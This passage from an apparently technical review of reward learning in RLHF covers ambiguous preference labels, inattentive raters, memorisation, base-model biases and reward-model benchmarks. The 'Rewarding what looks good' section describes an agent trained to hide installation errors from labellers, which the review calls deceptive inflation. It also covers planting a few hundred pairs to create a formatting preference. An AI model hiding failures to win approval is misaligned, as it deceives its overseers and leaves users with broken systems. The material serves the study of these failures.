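Adding a constant can also do harm if the reward model scores each step of a task. Knox and colleagues describe an agent that loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal. Adding 2 points to every step turns the loss into a gain, so the best policy becomes to avoid the goal forever. When labellers compare stretches of equal length, the extra points cancel out, so their choices would be the same under either reward. These comparisons therefore can't determine whether longer is better, even though nobody has confused length with quality.

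The split between a and b is harmful in almost any use, because it can reverse the order of two responses to the same prompt. Ambiguity about situations that could not arise in training is also harmful. An agent that acquires a new tool after training may be able to do things for which the comparisons never determined a reward. Skalse and colleagues point out that if the states an agent can reach in deployment are very different from those in training, no guarantee is possible, and the learned reward there depends mostly on the biases of the learning algorithm. They prove that for some other kinds of data, including expert demonstrations, even small changes in the consequences of actions can make the learned reward essentially arbitrary wherever those changes occur.

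### When raters miss something

Complete coverage would not help if the labellers couldn't see what makes one response better. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log odds of a labeller's choice as

η + β × Δ

where Δ is the real difference in quality, β is how much attention the comparison gets (not the penalty weight β used earlier), and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for a familiar format. If Δ is 0.2 and β is 1, labellers choose the better response 55% of the time. They do the same if Δ is 2 and β is 0.1. A near-even split can therefore mean that the responses are almost equally good, or that one has a serious flaw which few people noticed.

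The labels alone cannot show whether a choice reflects a labeller's preference or a default. Xing proves that for any set of choice probabilities and any candidate rewards, some combination of attention and defaults explains the data. A larger reward model or more labels of the same kind would not change this. A default that works like a bonus for one format also fits the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly, so a good fit is not evidence that labellers have no such default. In the two-feature example, discordant pairs would reveal how much weight labellers put on length, which may be more than length deserves.

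Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. Labellers prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but C's faults are obvious beside B's strengths, so they prefer B to C 88% of the time. With equal numbers of each comparison, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first because B's large margin over C raises its score above A's.

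Some real preference data can't be explained by any single set of scores. Xing tested 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare responses from two language models, and rejected the hypothesis that one score per model could account for them (p = 0.008). But the misfit was small, about 0.003 bits per comparison, and might have come from pooling different voters and prompts, so this isn't evidence that reversals are common.

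### Rewarding what looks good

Labellers may also see only part of what happened. For example, a person may read the log of an AI agent's software installation without checking the machine. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) assume that such a labeller forms beliefs about what the agent did and prefers whatever seems better on average, given those beliefs. Standard training treats the labeller as having seen everything, so the reward model learns how good the behaviour looks to the labeller rather than how good it is.

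In one of their examples, an agent has to install software called CUDA. It can run the normal installation, which logs any errors, or add a command that hides them. It can also skip the task. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the labeller cannot tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure.

In an invented example of how this goes wrong, a successful installation is worth 6, a skipped one 0, a failure with a visible error −4, and a failure with a hidden error −6, because the user doesn't know the system is broken. Half of all attempts fail. If the labeller thinks a silent log has a 10% chance of concealing a failure, the labeller values silence at 0.1 × (−6), or −0.6.

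| Policy | Real average value | Average value as it looks to the labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Install normally | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 2.7 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −0.6 |

A policy trained on these judgements learns to hide errors. Hiding errors would look worse than showing them only if the labeller put the chance of a concealed failure above two thirds.

Lang and colleagues name two failures, and define both by comparison with the best policy:

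- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy makes labellers overestimate its work by more, on average, and so looks better to them.
- **Overjustification:** the policy makes labellers underestimate its work by less, but does worse work in the process.

Hiding errors is deceptive inflation. Overjustification occurs in another example from Lang and colleagues, where a successful installation leaves no trace in the log. If the labeller tends to take the missing trace as a sign that the agent skipped the job, the agent learns to produce long logs, even though nobody wants to read them. Lang and colleagues prove that if what labellers see is fully determined by what happened, and the truly best policy doesn't look best to them, then any policy that does look best must show at least one of these failures. A later section describes experiments on misled raters that test whether this happens with real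 people.

A developer who knew exactly what labellers believed could only partly correct for those beliefs. In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent added the command to hide errors. The labels therefore determine only an average of the rewards for those two cases, weighted by how likely the labeller thinks each one is. As with a + b, many pairs of rewards fit, and some reward success with hidden errors so highly that the agent should always hide them. In four simulated tests by Lang and colleagues, accounting for the labeller's beliefs led to the best policy in three, but they attribute one of those three to luck because the ambiguity remained.

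Describing a person's beliefs about everything an agent might have done is also unrealistic. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling beliefs about a limited number of features instead. They recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some evaluators approved of videos in which the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought the hand had grasped it. A developer who knows that they believed this can take their approval as good evidence that they value grasping, and reward grasping from then on.

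The ambiguity disappears if labellers' beliefs linearly span the combinations of features that can really occur. That condition fails if labellers judge thoroughness entirely by length, because they never believe a short answer is thorough, even though some are. Lang and Forré also show that the developer's model of the beliefs can be inexact, as long as it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model can and still leaves no ambiguity. Their proposal to build such models from large pretrained networks is preliminary.

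### Low error, bad policy

Even if the labels are perfect, a reward model with a very small average error can lead to a very bad policy. Suppose one in 1,000 responses in the data has invented sources and deserves 0 points, while every other response deserves 5. A reward model gives 10 points to the responses with invented sources and scores the rest correctly. Its average error is 0.01 points, and it ranks about 99.8% of randomly drawn pairs correctly. A policy trained to maximise the score will invent sources every time. Its regret, which is how far its real average reward falls short of the best possible, is 5 points, the maximum in this example.

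A penalty for moving away from the starting policy may not prevent this. If the starting policy also invents sources once in 1,000 responses, the penalty for inventing them every time is β × log(1,000), or about 6.9β. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.69 points, which is less than the gain of 5.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error-regret mismatch. It can occur when the probability of a bad policy's behaviour in the data is lower than the error the developer will accept. A reward model can then be badly wrong about that behaviour while its average error stays low. They also prove that if the data distribution covers all possible behaviour, a low enough expected error guarantees low regret. How low it must be depends on how rare the bad behaviour is. In the example above, ruling out the mistake would require an average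 error below 0.01, and if sources were invented once in a million responses, the error would have to be below 0.00001. For any fixed level of error, some data distributions allow a mismatch, and Fluri and colleagues find similar problems when a penalty restrains the policy.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a guarantee for fitting the Bradley–Terry formula that covers only the kinds of pairs labellers compared, even when the formula is right and the data are unlimited. The paper also proposes a measure called connectivity, which is low when two scoring functions can agree closely on the training pairs and still differ on the responses that matter.

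They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on pairs from one of these, UltraFeedback. Two datasets that emphasise safety had low connectivity to the test pairs, and the models trained on them were right about 74% and 75% of the time, compared with 82% for the model trained on UltraFeedback itself. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so these figures measure agreement with that model. Connectivity did not fully explain the differences, since the model trained on the dataset with the highest connectivity reached only 78%.

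### Learners with habits

Preference data alone cannot justify a reward model's preferences. Justifying them also requires assumptions about how raters judge, whether the comparisons cover what the policy will produce, or how training selects among the reward functions that fit the data.

A defender of reward models may argue that a bad function can fit the labels and still be unlikely to be learned. Real training does not pick at random from all the functions that fit, and many of them are so contrived that no network would ever learn them.

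This reply is fair but incomplete, as the two-feature model shows. Both weights start at zero and are trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Since quality and length differ by the same amount in every training pair, each step changes a and b equally, and both end at 1.1. Training therefore produces the same split every time, and the resulting model gives the better answer in a discordant pair a probability of 0.50.

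But even with the same labels and training method, the split depends on how strong each feature's signal is in the learner's input. If the signal for length is three times as strong as the signal for quality, the weight on length grows three times as fast and each unit of it counts three times as much, so length gets nine times the credit. In the original units, a is 0.22 and b is 1.98, and the better answer's probability on a discordant pair falls to 0.15. If the signal for quality is three times as strong instead, that probability rises to 0.85.

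A general preference for simple functions wouldn't necessarily favour quality either, since counting words is simpler than checking facts. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a related result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who studied learners that use a person's behaviour to infer both the person's values and how they make decisions. Even if the learner favours the simplest overall explanation, some degenerate explanations always remain that get the values wrong.

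These results all concern idealised learners. A large pretrained network may well do better, because it may already represent accuracy when preference training begins. To rely on this, a developer would need to know beforehand how strongly the base model represents each feature.

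## Evidence from the training data and the base model

Debunking a reward model's preference requires a specific account of where it came from. The obvious places to look are the preference data and the base model. Some researchers have described what the labels reward. Others have retrained the model with something changed and checked whether the preference changed too. Retraining gives much better evidence of a cause. But a preference with a known cause can still favor better responses, so it matters what the researchers changed.

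### What the labels reward

The simplest way to audit a preference dataset is to count how often a feature appears in preferred and rejected responses. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) did this for features such as bold text, lists and exclamation marks. In about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of preferred responses contained bold text, compared with 4.5% of rejected ones. When GPT-4 judged responses on the AlpacaEval benchmark, the figures were 43% and 17%.

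These counts sometimes match a reward model's preferences. In one collection of 700,000 pairs, bold text, lists, links and an affirmative tone were slightly more common in the preferred responses, while emojis and exclamation marks were slightly less common. FsfairX, a reward model trained on that collection, favored the first four features and disfavored the last two.

Preferences match the training data much less closely for Zephyr, a chat model whose output probabilities can serve as scores. In its preference data, exclamation marks were slightly more common in rejected responses (24.0% against 22.5%), yet Zephyr favoured responses with exclamation marks 72% of the time. Lists were more common in preferred responses, but Zephyr showed no preference for or against them. Zhang and colleagues call Zephyr's results consistent with its data, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

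A count also covers only the features that somebody thought to count. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) automates the search for features. The method turns each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its content, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active units, reduces the difference to 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model then describes each feature, and another checks the description against 300 further pairs. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

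Here are some of the features they found:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Community Alignment (conversations about values) | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
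| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

On average, the features recovered 67% of a full reward model's improvement over chance in predicting the labels. The features also show that datasets can conflict. Voters on Chatbot Arena disliked refusals and often chose toxic content over them, while the HH-RLHF labellers preferred responses that deflected unethical requests. A developer who mixes the two datasets therefore trains on contradictory labels.

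Movva and colleagues caution that the features may not have caused people's choices. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. The method could therefore produce the same list of features for a dataset whose labels closely followed accuracy and one whose labels ignored it.

They did go beyond description in one test, where they relabelled the Chatbot Arena examples in which voters had favoured harmful content over a refusal, and retrained on the result. Safety on the benchmark RewardBench 2 improved by 37%, with no loss in overall performance. This is good evidence that the original labels caused the unsafe behaviour, and here the cause looks like a bad one.

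*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) audited a reward model's scores before and after its developers added HH-RLHF to its training data. GPT-4 marked the dataset's 160,800 pairs for 19 features, and a regression estimated how many points each feature was worth. With other features equal, harmless responses scored 0.85 points lower than harmful ones before the addition and 2.09 points higher afterwards. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81. The new preference for harmlessness almost certainly came from the added data, but that is no reason to distrust it, because the data was meant to teach harmlessness.

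Even after this training, the reward model gave the rejected response the higher score in 26% of pairs. Some of these disagreements may be due to wrong labels. Where the reward model had disagreed with the human label both before and after training, GPT-4 agreed with the human only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where the reward model had agreed both times. However, two language models can also make the same mistake.

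### What reward models memorise

A reward model can agree with a label because it has learned something general, or because it has seen that label. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, set out to tell these apart. They used two datasets:

- **PRISM** has 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 people, who compared responses from 21 language models.
- **COMMUNITY**, an English-language part of Community Alignment, has 137,000 pairs from about 770 people. A single language model wrote all the responses.

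For each dataset, 25 reward models were trained on different subsets of the people who chose between responses. Each pair of responses was in the training data of 20 models but not the other five. A pair's counterfactual memorisation is the average probability that the 20 models gave to the response the person chose, minus the average that the other five gave to it.

Suppose the models that trained on a pair give the chosen response a probability of 0.95, and the models that didn't give it 0.90. Memorisation is the difference, 0.05, so the models would have had this preference without the pair. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.30, memorisation is 0.60, and the models agree with the label only because they trained on it. Their preference then reflects one person's judgement and gives a user no further reason to believe it.

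The team tried to predict these numbers from 84 features of the responses together with information about the people and the language models. The share of the variance they could explain was substantial:

| | PRISM | COMMUNITY |
|---|---|---|
| Probability when trained on the pair | 56% | 63% |
| Probability when not trained on it | 52% | 38% |
| Memorisation (the difference) | 39% | 33% |

In PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation was which language models had written the two responses. The reward models were not given these language models' names, so they must have relied on style. On unseen pairs, the reward models did badly when the person had chosen a response from a language model whose responses they usually scored low.

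The reward models' ranking of the 21 language models was close to people's ranking, with a rank correlation between 0.81 and 0.85. If the language models that people favour write better answers, their style is a rough guide to quality, so a score can depend on which model wrote the answer and still be related to quality.

In COMMUNITY, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with no more than a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these people's English or in the topics they discussed. The main difference was that almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment. The team concludes that the reward models memorised a trait of this group, which would be an accident of how the dataset was assembled. These people may also have wanted different things from a response. They made up only about 14% of the participants, and a single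 score cannot satisfy two groups that disagree unless something in the text indicates which group is asking.

Both sets of reward models also memorised easy pairs, in which people strongly preferred one response. When a pair was in the training data, the probability rose with the strength of the preference, but in PRISM the probability on unseen pairs hardly changed. Verhoeven and colleagues think a good reward model would do the opposite, handling the obvious cases by general rules and memorising the hard ones. Part of the effect in PRISM comes from the training formula, which took the strength of the preference into account. The formula for COMMUNITY didn't, but strength of preference was still the best predictor of memorisation there.

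On unseen pairs, the reward models favoured longer responses and those that complied with the request. They had to memorise the exceptions, such as pairs where the person chose a refusal or a one-word answer.

Leaving people out of the training data is an intervention, so high memorisation shows that a preference came from particular people's labels, but not that those labels were wrong. The findings about authorship, recruitment and length are weaker evidence because, as Verhoeven and colleagues say, they are associations. The estimates are also noisy, with only five models per unseen pair. To bring out memorisation, the team trained for longer than was best for accuracy. They used a small base model with 1 billion parameters. A reduced version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results, but both models are much smaller than the largest reward models. When the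 team tried the sparse-autoencoder method on their data, they had difficulty reproducing the features that Movva and colleagues had reported.

### Tracing a preference to single labels

Retraining a reward model once for every pair in a large dataset would cost far too much. Influence functions estimate what would happen without retraining. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply them to reward models with this formula:

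influence of pair i = −(∇L)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Here ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on pair i, or how fast that loss changes with each model parameter. ∇L is the gradient of the loss on a small validation set of pairs that the developer trusts. H measures how sharply the training loss curves. The result is the rate at which the validation loss would rise if training gave pair i slightly more weight. A pair with positive influence makes the reward model worse, as measured on the validation set.

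For example, a reward model might have only one weight, on length, and a validation set that favours concise answers. Raising the weight increases the validation loss at a rate of 2 per unit and reduces the loss on pair i, in which the longer answer won, at a rate of 0.5 per unit. If the curvature is 4, the pair's influence is −2 × (1/4) × (−0.5) = 0.25, which is positive, so the pair counts as harmful.

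For a large language model, H is too big to invert, so Min and colleagues approximate it. Nobody can check the approximation against the exact answer at that scale, so they tested it on planted errors. In 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs, they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses, and in a separate experiment they flipped 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. Given a random flipped pair and a random untouched one, the method gave the flipped pair the higher influence 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Guessing would give 50%, and comparable scoring methods reached about 60%.

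They then applied the method to the original labels, with a validation set of concise, helpful answers. People checked the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence and 100 pairs chosen at random:

| | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most harmful influence | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The mislabelled pairs are some of the best evidence that part of a preference for length can come from labellers' mistakes. But this evidence depends on the people who checked the labels, because influence alone doesn't show whether a label is wrong. By the same estimate, the 38 correctly labelled pairs also pushed the reward model away from concise answers. A correct label can still help teach a shortcut if the better answer happens to be the longer one.

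The results also depend heavily on the validation set. When Min and colleagues drew it from a different dataset, the 80% figure fell to 62%. Finding labels that favour brevity would require different validation pairs, which would produce a different list of harmful labels.

### A few hundred planted pairs

Zhang and colleagues studied how little data it takes to give a reward model a preference for certain formatting. They removed every example containing that formatting from a set of 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs, then added a small number of pairs in which the two responses had the same content but the preferred one used bold text or a list. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 pairs per feature that differed only in formatting.

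| Planted pairs, relative to the original data | Preferred the bold version | Preferred the list version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

In this dataset, 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. The planted labels couldn't have reflected accuracy, because both responses in each pair had the same content. Unless the formatting itself made a response easier to read, the experiment produced a preference whose cause had nothing to do with quality.

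This effect is less surprising than the percentages make it look, because the remaining pairs contained no examples of the formatting and so nothing in them contradicted the planted labels. In the two-feature model from the previous section, a weight depends only on the pairs in which its feature varies, however many other pairs there are. The same 500 pairs would probably have less effect in an ordinary dataset, where formatting also varies in thousands of other pairs. The experiment shows only that formatting preferences can arise this way. A reward model in use may have acquired one because its labellers found lists easier to follow.

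The reward model with no planted pairs still chose the bold version 57.5% of the time. With 200 test pairs, that is about two standard errors above an even split, so the result may be partly chance. If the preference is real, it didn't come from any labelled example of bold text, and the base model is an obvious possible source.

### The same labels on different base models

Two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, preferred different answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama favored variations of "Freedom". Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, investigated whether this was part of a pattern.

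The study compared how ten leading open reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, ranked words in response to 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and tested. Some concern agency, or individual achievement ("success", "skills"), and others concern communion, or relationships ("love", "friends").

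When the question was about the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma reward models did. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The difference was moderate, and the ten top-scoring words of a Llama reward model still included more communion words than agency words, 3.67 versus 2.33 on average. Those of a Gemma reward model included an average of five communion words and no agency words.

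Christian and colleagues found the same split in the language models themselves, including the pretrained versions, by looking at how probable each word was as an answer. They also used a result from the theory of reinforcement learning. If training with the penalty described earlier turns a starting policy π₀ into π, the reward it used must have been:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a constant for each prompt

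The formula works for any two language models, so it can be used to calculate the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. The result was weighted by how likely each word was, to stop very improbable words from dominating. On the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma model with a Llama model.

The most convincing evidence comes from reward models trained for the study on small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical preference data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed over the first third of training and then persisted. With another dataset, the gap shrank as the number of pairs grew, and closing it seemed to require about 100,000. But even that many didn't close the gap between these models and one built on Qwen, a third family of language models.

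Since the labels were the same, they can't explain the differences between these reward models. Labels therefore don't fully determine what a reward model prefers, even in practice. The base model also affects its preferences, and this effect is separate from anyone's judgement of the responses. When two such reward models rank the same two answers in opposite orders, at most one can be right by any given standard, so at least one has a preference that doesn't follow quality there. The experiment doesn't show which one, and for "Love" and "Freedom" there may be no correct ranking.

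A reward model can also inherit good preferences from its base model. One that favours the correct date for the Peace of Westphalia probably got that preference from its base model too. The single-word answers are another reason for caution, since they are very different from what reward models normally score, although Christian and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar patterns in somewhat longer responses.

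### Rerunning the training with quality changed

The argument from origins depends on the premise that training would have produced the same preference whichever response was better. To test this directly, researchers would have to vary response quality while holding the suspected cause fixed. None of the retraining experiments did this, since they varied only the labels, the formatting or the base model.

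For length, the experiment could work like this:

1. Take pairs in which one answer is longer, and make two versions of the dataset. In one version, put a factual error in each shorter answer. In the other, put it in each longer answer. Keep the prompts, lengths and formatting the same.
2. Have similar groups of labellers label the two versions, with the same instructions and time limits.
3. Train several reward models on each version, from the same base model and with the same settings.
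4. Measure how often they prefer the longer answer on new pairs made in the same way.

The premise is true, at least for length and factual errors, if the two sets of reward models prefer the longer answer equally often. It is false if the models trained on the version with errors in the longer answers switch to preferring the shorter answers. The two rates could also be used as p and q in the earlier Bayes calculation.

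The new labels are needed to find out whether labellers, under their usual conditions, would have chosen differently, which is still an open question. Flipping the old labels would show only that reward models follow labels, which nobody doubts.

Suppose labellers who notice an error always choose the correct answer, and those who don't notice it choose the longer answer 70% of the time. The results would then depend on how many errors they notice:

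| Errors noticed | Longer answer wins, error in shorter | Longer answer wins, error in longer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 63% |
| 30% | 79% | 49% |
| 50% | 85% | 35% |

If labellers notice 10% of the errors, they choose the longer answer most of the time in both versions, and training will favour it even when it is wrong. If they notice half, the majority switches to the shorter answer, with the switch happening at about 29%. So the debunker's premise could be true of a dataset labelled in a hurry and false of one labelled with care, even if the resulting reward models had the same preference for long answers.

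A reward model could switch preferences in this experiment without being able to recognise any errors, just by learning that short answers win in one version and long answers in the other. The experiment therefore tests whether training responds to which kind of answer is generally better. To test whether a finished reward model responds when one particular answer gets worse, researchers need counterfactual pairs, in which they edit a response and score it again.

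Training the reward models would be affordable, since Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 per dataset, but collecting two full sets of labels would cost more. The experiment also requires a way to make an answer worse by a standard that doesn't depend on the labellers. Researchers have no such standard for answers like "Love" and "Freedom", so they can identify what causes these preferences but can't test whether the preferences follow quality.

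## Held-out tests: what agreement with unseen labels shows

People can test a reward model's preferences even if they can't reconstruct where those preferences came from. The usual test uses preference pairs kept out of training. The model scores both responses in each pair, and its held-out accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response labelled as better.

Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models agree with some labels only because they trained on those pairs. A held-out test excludes those pairs, so it rules out one poor explanation of the agreement, that the model memorized the labels.

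A reward model can do well on a held-out test by relying on a shortcut feature that works equally well on the training pairs and the test pairs. Developers often split a single dataset at random, so the same labellers judged both sets under the same time pressure, and the same language models wrote the responses. If the labellers tended to pick longer answers, a reward model that learned to prefer length will do well on the test. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a similar problem when people judge a reward model by the policy it trains. Human approval supplies both the training signal and the evaluation, so errors in the two tend to coincide.

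### Two models with the same score

Suppose a test has 1,000 held-out pairs, and the longer answer is better in 900 of them. One reward model always prefers the longer answer. Another prefers the better answer but makes random mistakes 10% of the time, whichever answer is longer.

| | Longer answer better (900 pairs) | Shorter answer better (100 pairs) | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 900 right | 0 right | 90% |
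| Quality, with 10% error | 810 right | 90 right | 90% |

Overall held-out accuracy doesn't distinguish these models, so developers should separately report accuracy on the 100 discordant pairs, where the models differ. They should also report accuracy on the other 900 pairs, because a model that always prefers the shorter answer would get every discordant pair right.

These two accuracies give us p and q in the earlier Bayes calculation. If A is the longer answer, p is how often the model prefers A when A is better, and q is how often it prefers A when B is better. For the model that follows quality, p is 0.9 and q is 0.1. For the length-only model, both are 1, so its preference adds nothing to what the lengths show. The debunking argument works only if q is as high as p, and a test like this can show that q is lower, at least for length and for pairs of this kind.

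A hundred discordant pairs are enough to distinguish a score of 0% from 90%, but not 88% from 92%, since the standard error on a score of 90% is 3 points.

All this assumes the labels are right. Suppose instead that hurried labellers marked the longer answer as better in 60 of the 100 discordant pairs. The length-only model now agrees with 960 labels, while the model that follows quality agrees with about 852 because it disagrees with most of the mistaken ones. The worse model therefore scores 11 points higher on held-out accuracy. Reporting the 40 correctly labelled discordant pairs separately would still expose the length-only model, which gets none of them right, but it wouldn't reveal that the other 60 labels are mistaken, which would take a better source of labels.

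### Benchmarks that control for style

Most published accuracy figures come from public benchmarks. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced the first widely used one. The benchmark includes pairs in which one response has a subtle but verifiable fault, such as a bug or a false statement.

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) objected that benchmarks often take the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model can pass by recognising the strong model's style. In their own benchmark, GPT-4o wrote most of the responses, both better and worse. For general questions, they prompted it to insert factual errors into good answers, and people checked that the errors were there. For maths and programming, they sampled several answers and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed.

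They then had GPT-4o produce each response in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with headings, lists and bold type. Comparing each version of the correct response with each version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt, for about 1,300 prompts. Comparisons are "easy" if the correct response has the more elaborate style and "normal" if the styles match. They are "hard" if the incorrect response has the more elaborate style, which makes them discordant pairs for style.

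In one of their examples, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it wrong. When the wrong sentence also had an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, it scored 4.66.

Here are four of the reward models they tested:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
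|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

BTRM and SOLAR have nearly the same average, but BTRM strongly favours elaborate responses, while SOLAR, a chat model like Zephyr, slightly favours plain ones.

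All four of these models respond to correctness to some extent, even the one that scores 34.5% on hard pairs. A model that responded only to style would get a hard comparison wrong whenever it got the matching easy one right, so its easy and hard scores would add up to 100%. For these models they add up to between 125% and 137%. Liu and colleagues are therefore too harsh when they compare the hard scores with the 50% that guessing would achieve and conclude that many reward models are closer to "style preference models".

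A preference is more trustworthy when it goes against the model's bias. If both responses are equally likely to be correct beforehand, the one Skywork prefers has a 62.5% probability of being correct when it is the more elaborate response and 81% when it is the plainer one.

The results were worst where correctness is easiest to check. Skywork scored 28.4% on hard maths comparisons and 30.7% on hard programming ones, but averaged 95.7% on safety. On general questions, the hard comparisons can set a correct answer of about 40 tokens against a flawed one of about 400, and a reader who wanted the detail might accept one error. The benchmark measures checked correctness, which is a reasonable choice but not the only one.

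These scores date from 2024, but researchers still use the benchmark, including in *AdaJudge* (2026). *Think Twice* (2025) reports that another reward model in the Skywork series scored 93.8% on RewardBench but 67.3% on RM-Bench, which shows how much the choice of pairs matters.

### New questions and more wrong answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the original benchmark with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unreleased questions that people had asked a chatbot. The team also checked that the prompts didn't overlap with twenty widely used tests of language models. For most prompts, a reward model has to score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time.

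The benchmark covers factual accuracy, maths, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". The sixth category, called Ties, contains questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven. A reward model loses credit if its scores for "red" and "green" differ by more than its scores for right and wrong answers. This tests for arbitrary preferences, such as those between "Love" and "Freedom", but it works only where people agree on which answers are equally good.

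Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall score in the team's 2025 results, at 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on staying on topic and 66.3% on following precise instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to act as a judge, scored 79.5% overall but had the highest maths score among the leading models, at 89.8%.

Reward models score about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original, but part of the drop comes from the format, which requires a model to score the correct answer above three wrong ones. A model that scores the correct answer above any one wrong answer 93% of the time would score it above all three only about 80% of the time if its mistakes were independent. So a fall from 93% to 80% wouldn't by itself mean that the new questions are harder or that developers had tuned their models to the old ones.

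There is some evidence of such tuning, however. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, whose scores on the old and new benchmarks matched more closely than those of other developers' models. They suggest that outside developers may have optimised for the original benchmark, but this evidence does not prove that anyone trained on the test pairs.

RM-Bench and at least two other benchmarks take their prompts from the original RewardBench, so good scores on all of them are weaker evidence than good scores on independent benchmarks. Malik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.96 between RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench across 17 reward models, but they deliberately trained three of these models on flipped labels, and any sensible benchmark would rank those three last. Without them, the correlation in their data is about 0.78.

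They also found that reward models slightly favour text written by their own base model or its close relatives. A benchmark with responses from only one language model could therefore give an advantage to reward models built on that model, so theirs uses responses from 20.

### Passing without the relevant information

A model can also score well on a test for something other than what the test's name suggests. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can tell which answer suits a particular user. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each of the benchmark's 2,830 questions, one that met the user's known requirements and one that avoided them. Gemini 3 Flash also got the best result in any of the three subject areas, 75.94%.

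In the main test, the reward models received no information about the user beyond the question, yet many chose the intended answer about two thirds of the time. Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between what these users wanted and what people generally want. Their human ratings support that explanation. On a five-point helpfulness scale, the intended answers averaged between 4.89 and 4.97 in the three areas, and the others between 4.30 and 4.55. A reward model that detected only general helpfulness could therefore score well above chance on a test of personalisation.

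The team also gave the models each user's history, which made most of them less accurate. When the team trained a separate model to turn the history into a list of likely requirements, accuracy returned to its original level and often exceeded it.

### From test scores to better outputs

Developers mostly want to use a benchmark to find the reward model that will produce the best outputs. Which model that is depends on how they use the score.

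Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-n sampling, using 16 responses per prompt from a fairly weak language model. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the responses it selected was 0.87. They chose a weak language model because a strong one answers correctly so often that the reward model's choice hardly matters.

They also used 17 reward models to train a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy came from Tulu, a family of language models built on Llama, and had an average score of 54.1 across nine tasks before this training.

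| Reward models used | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|
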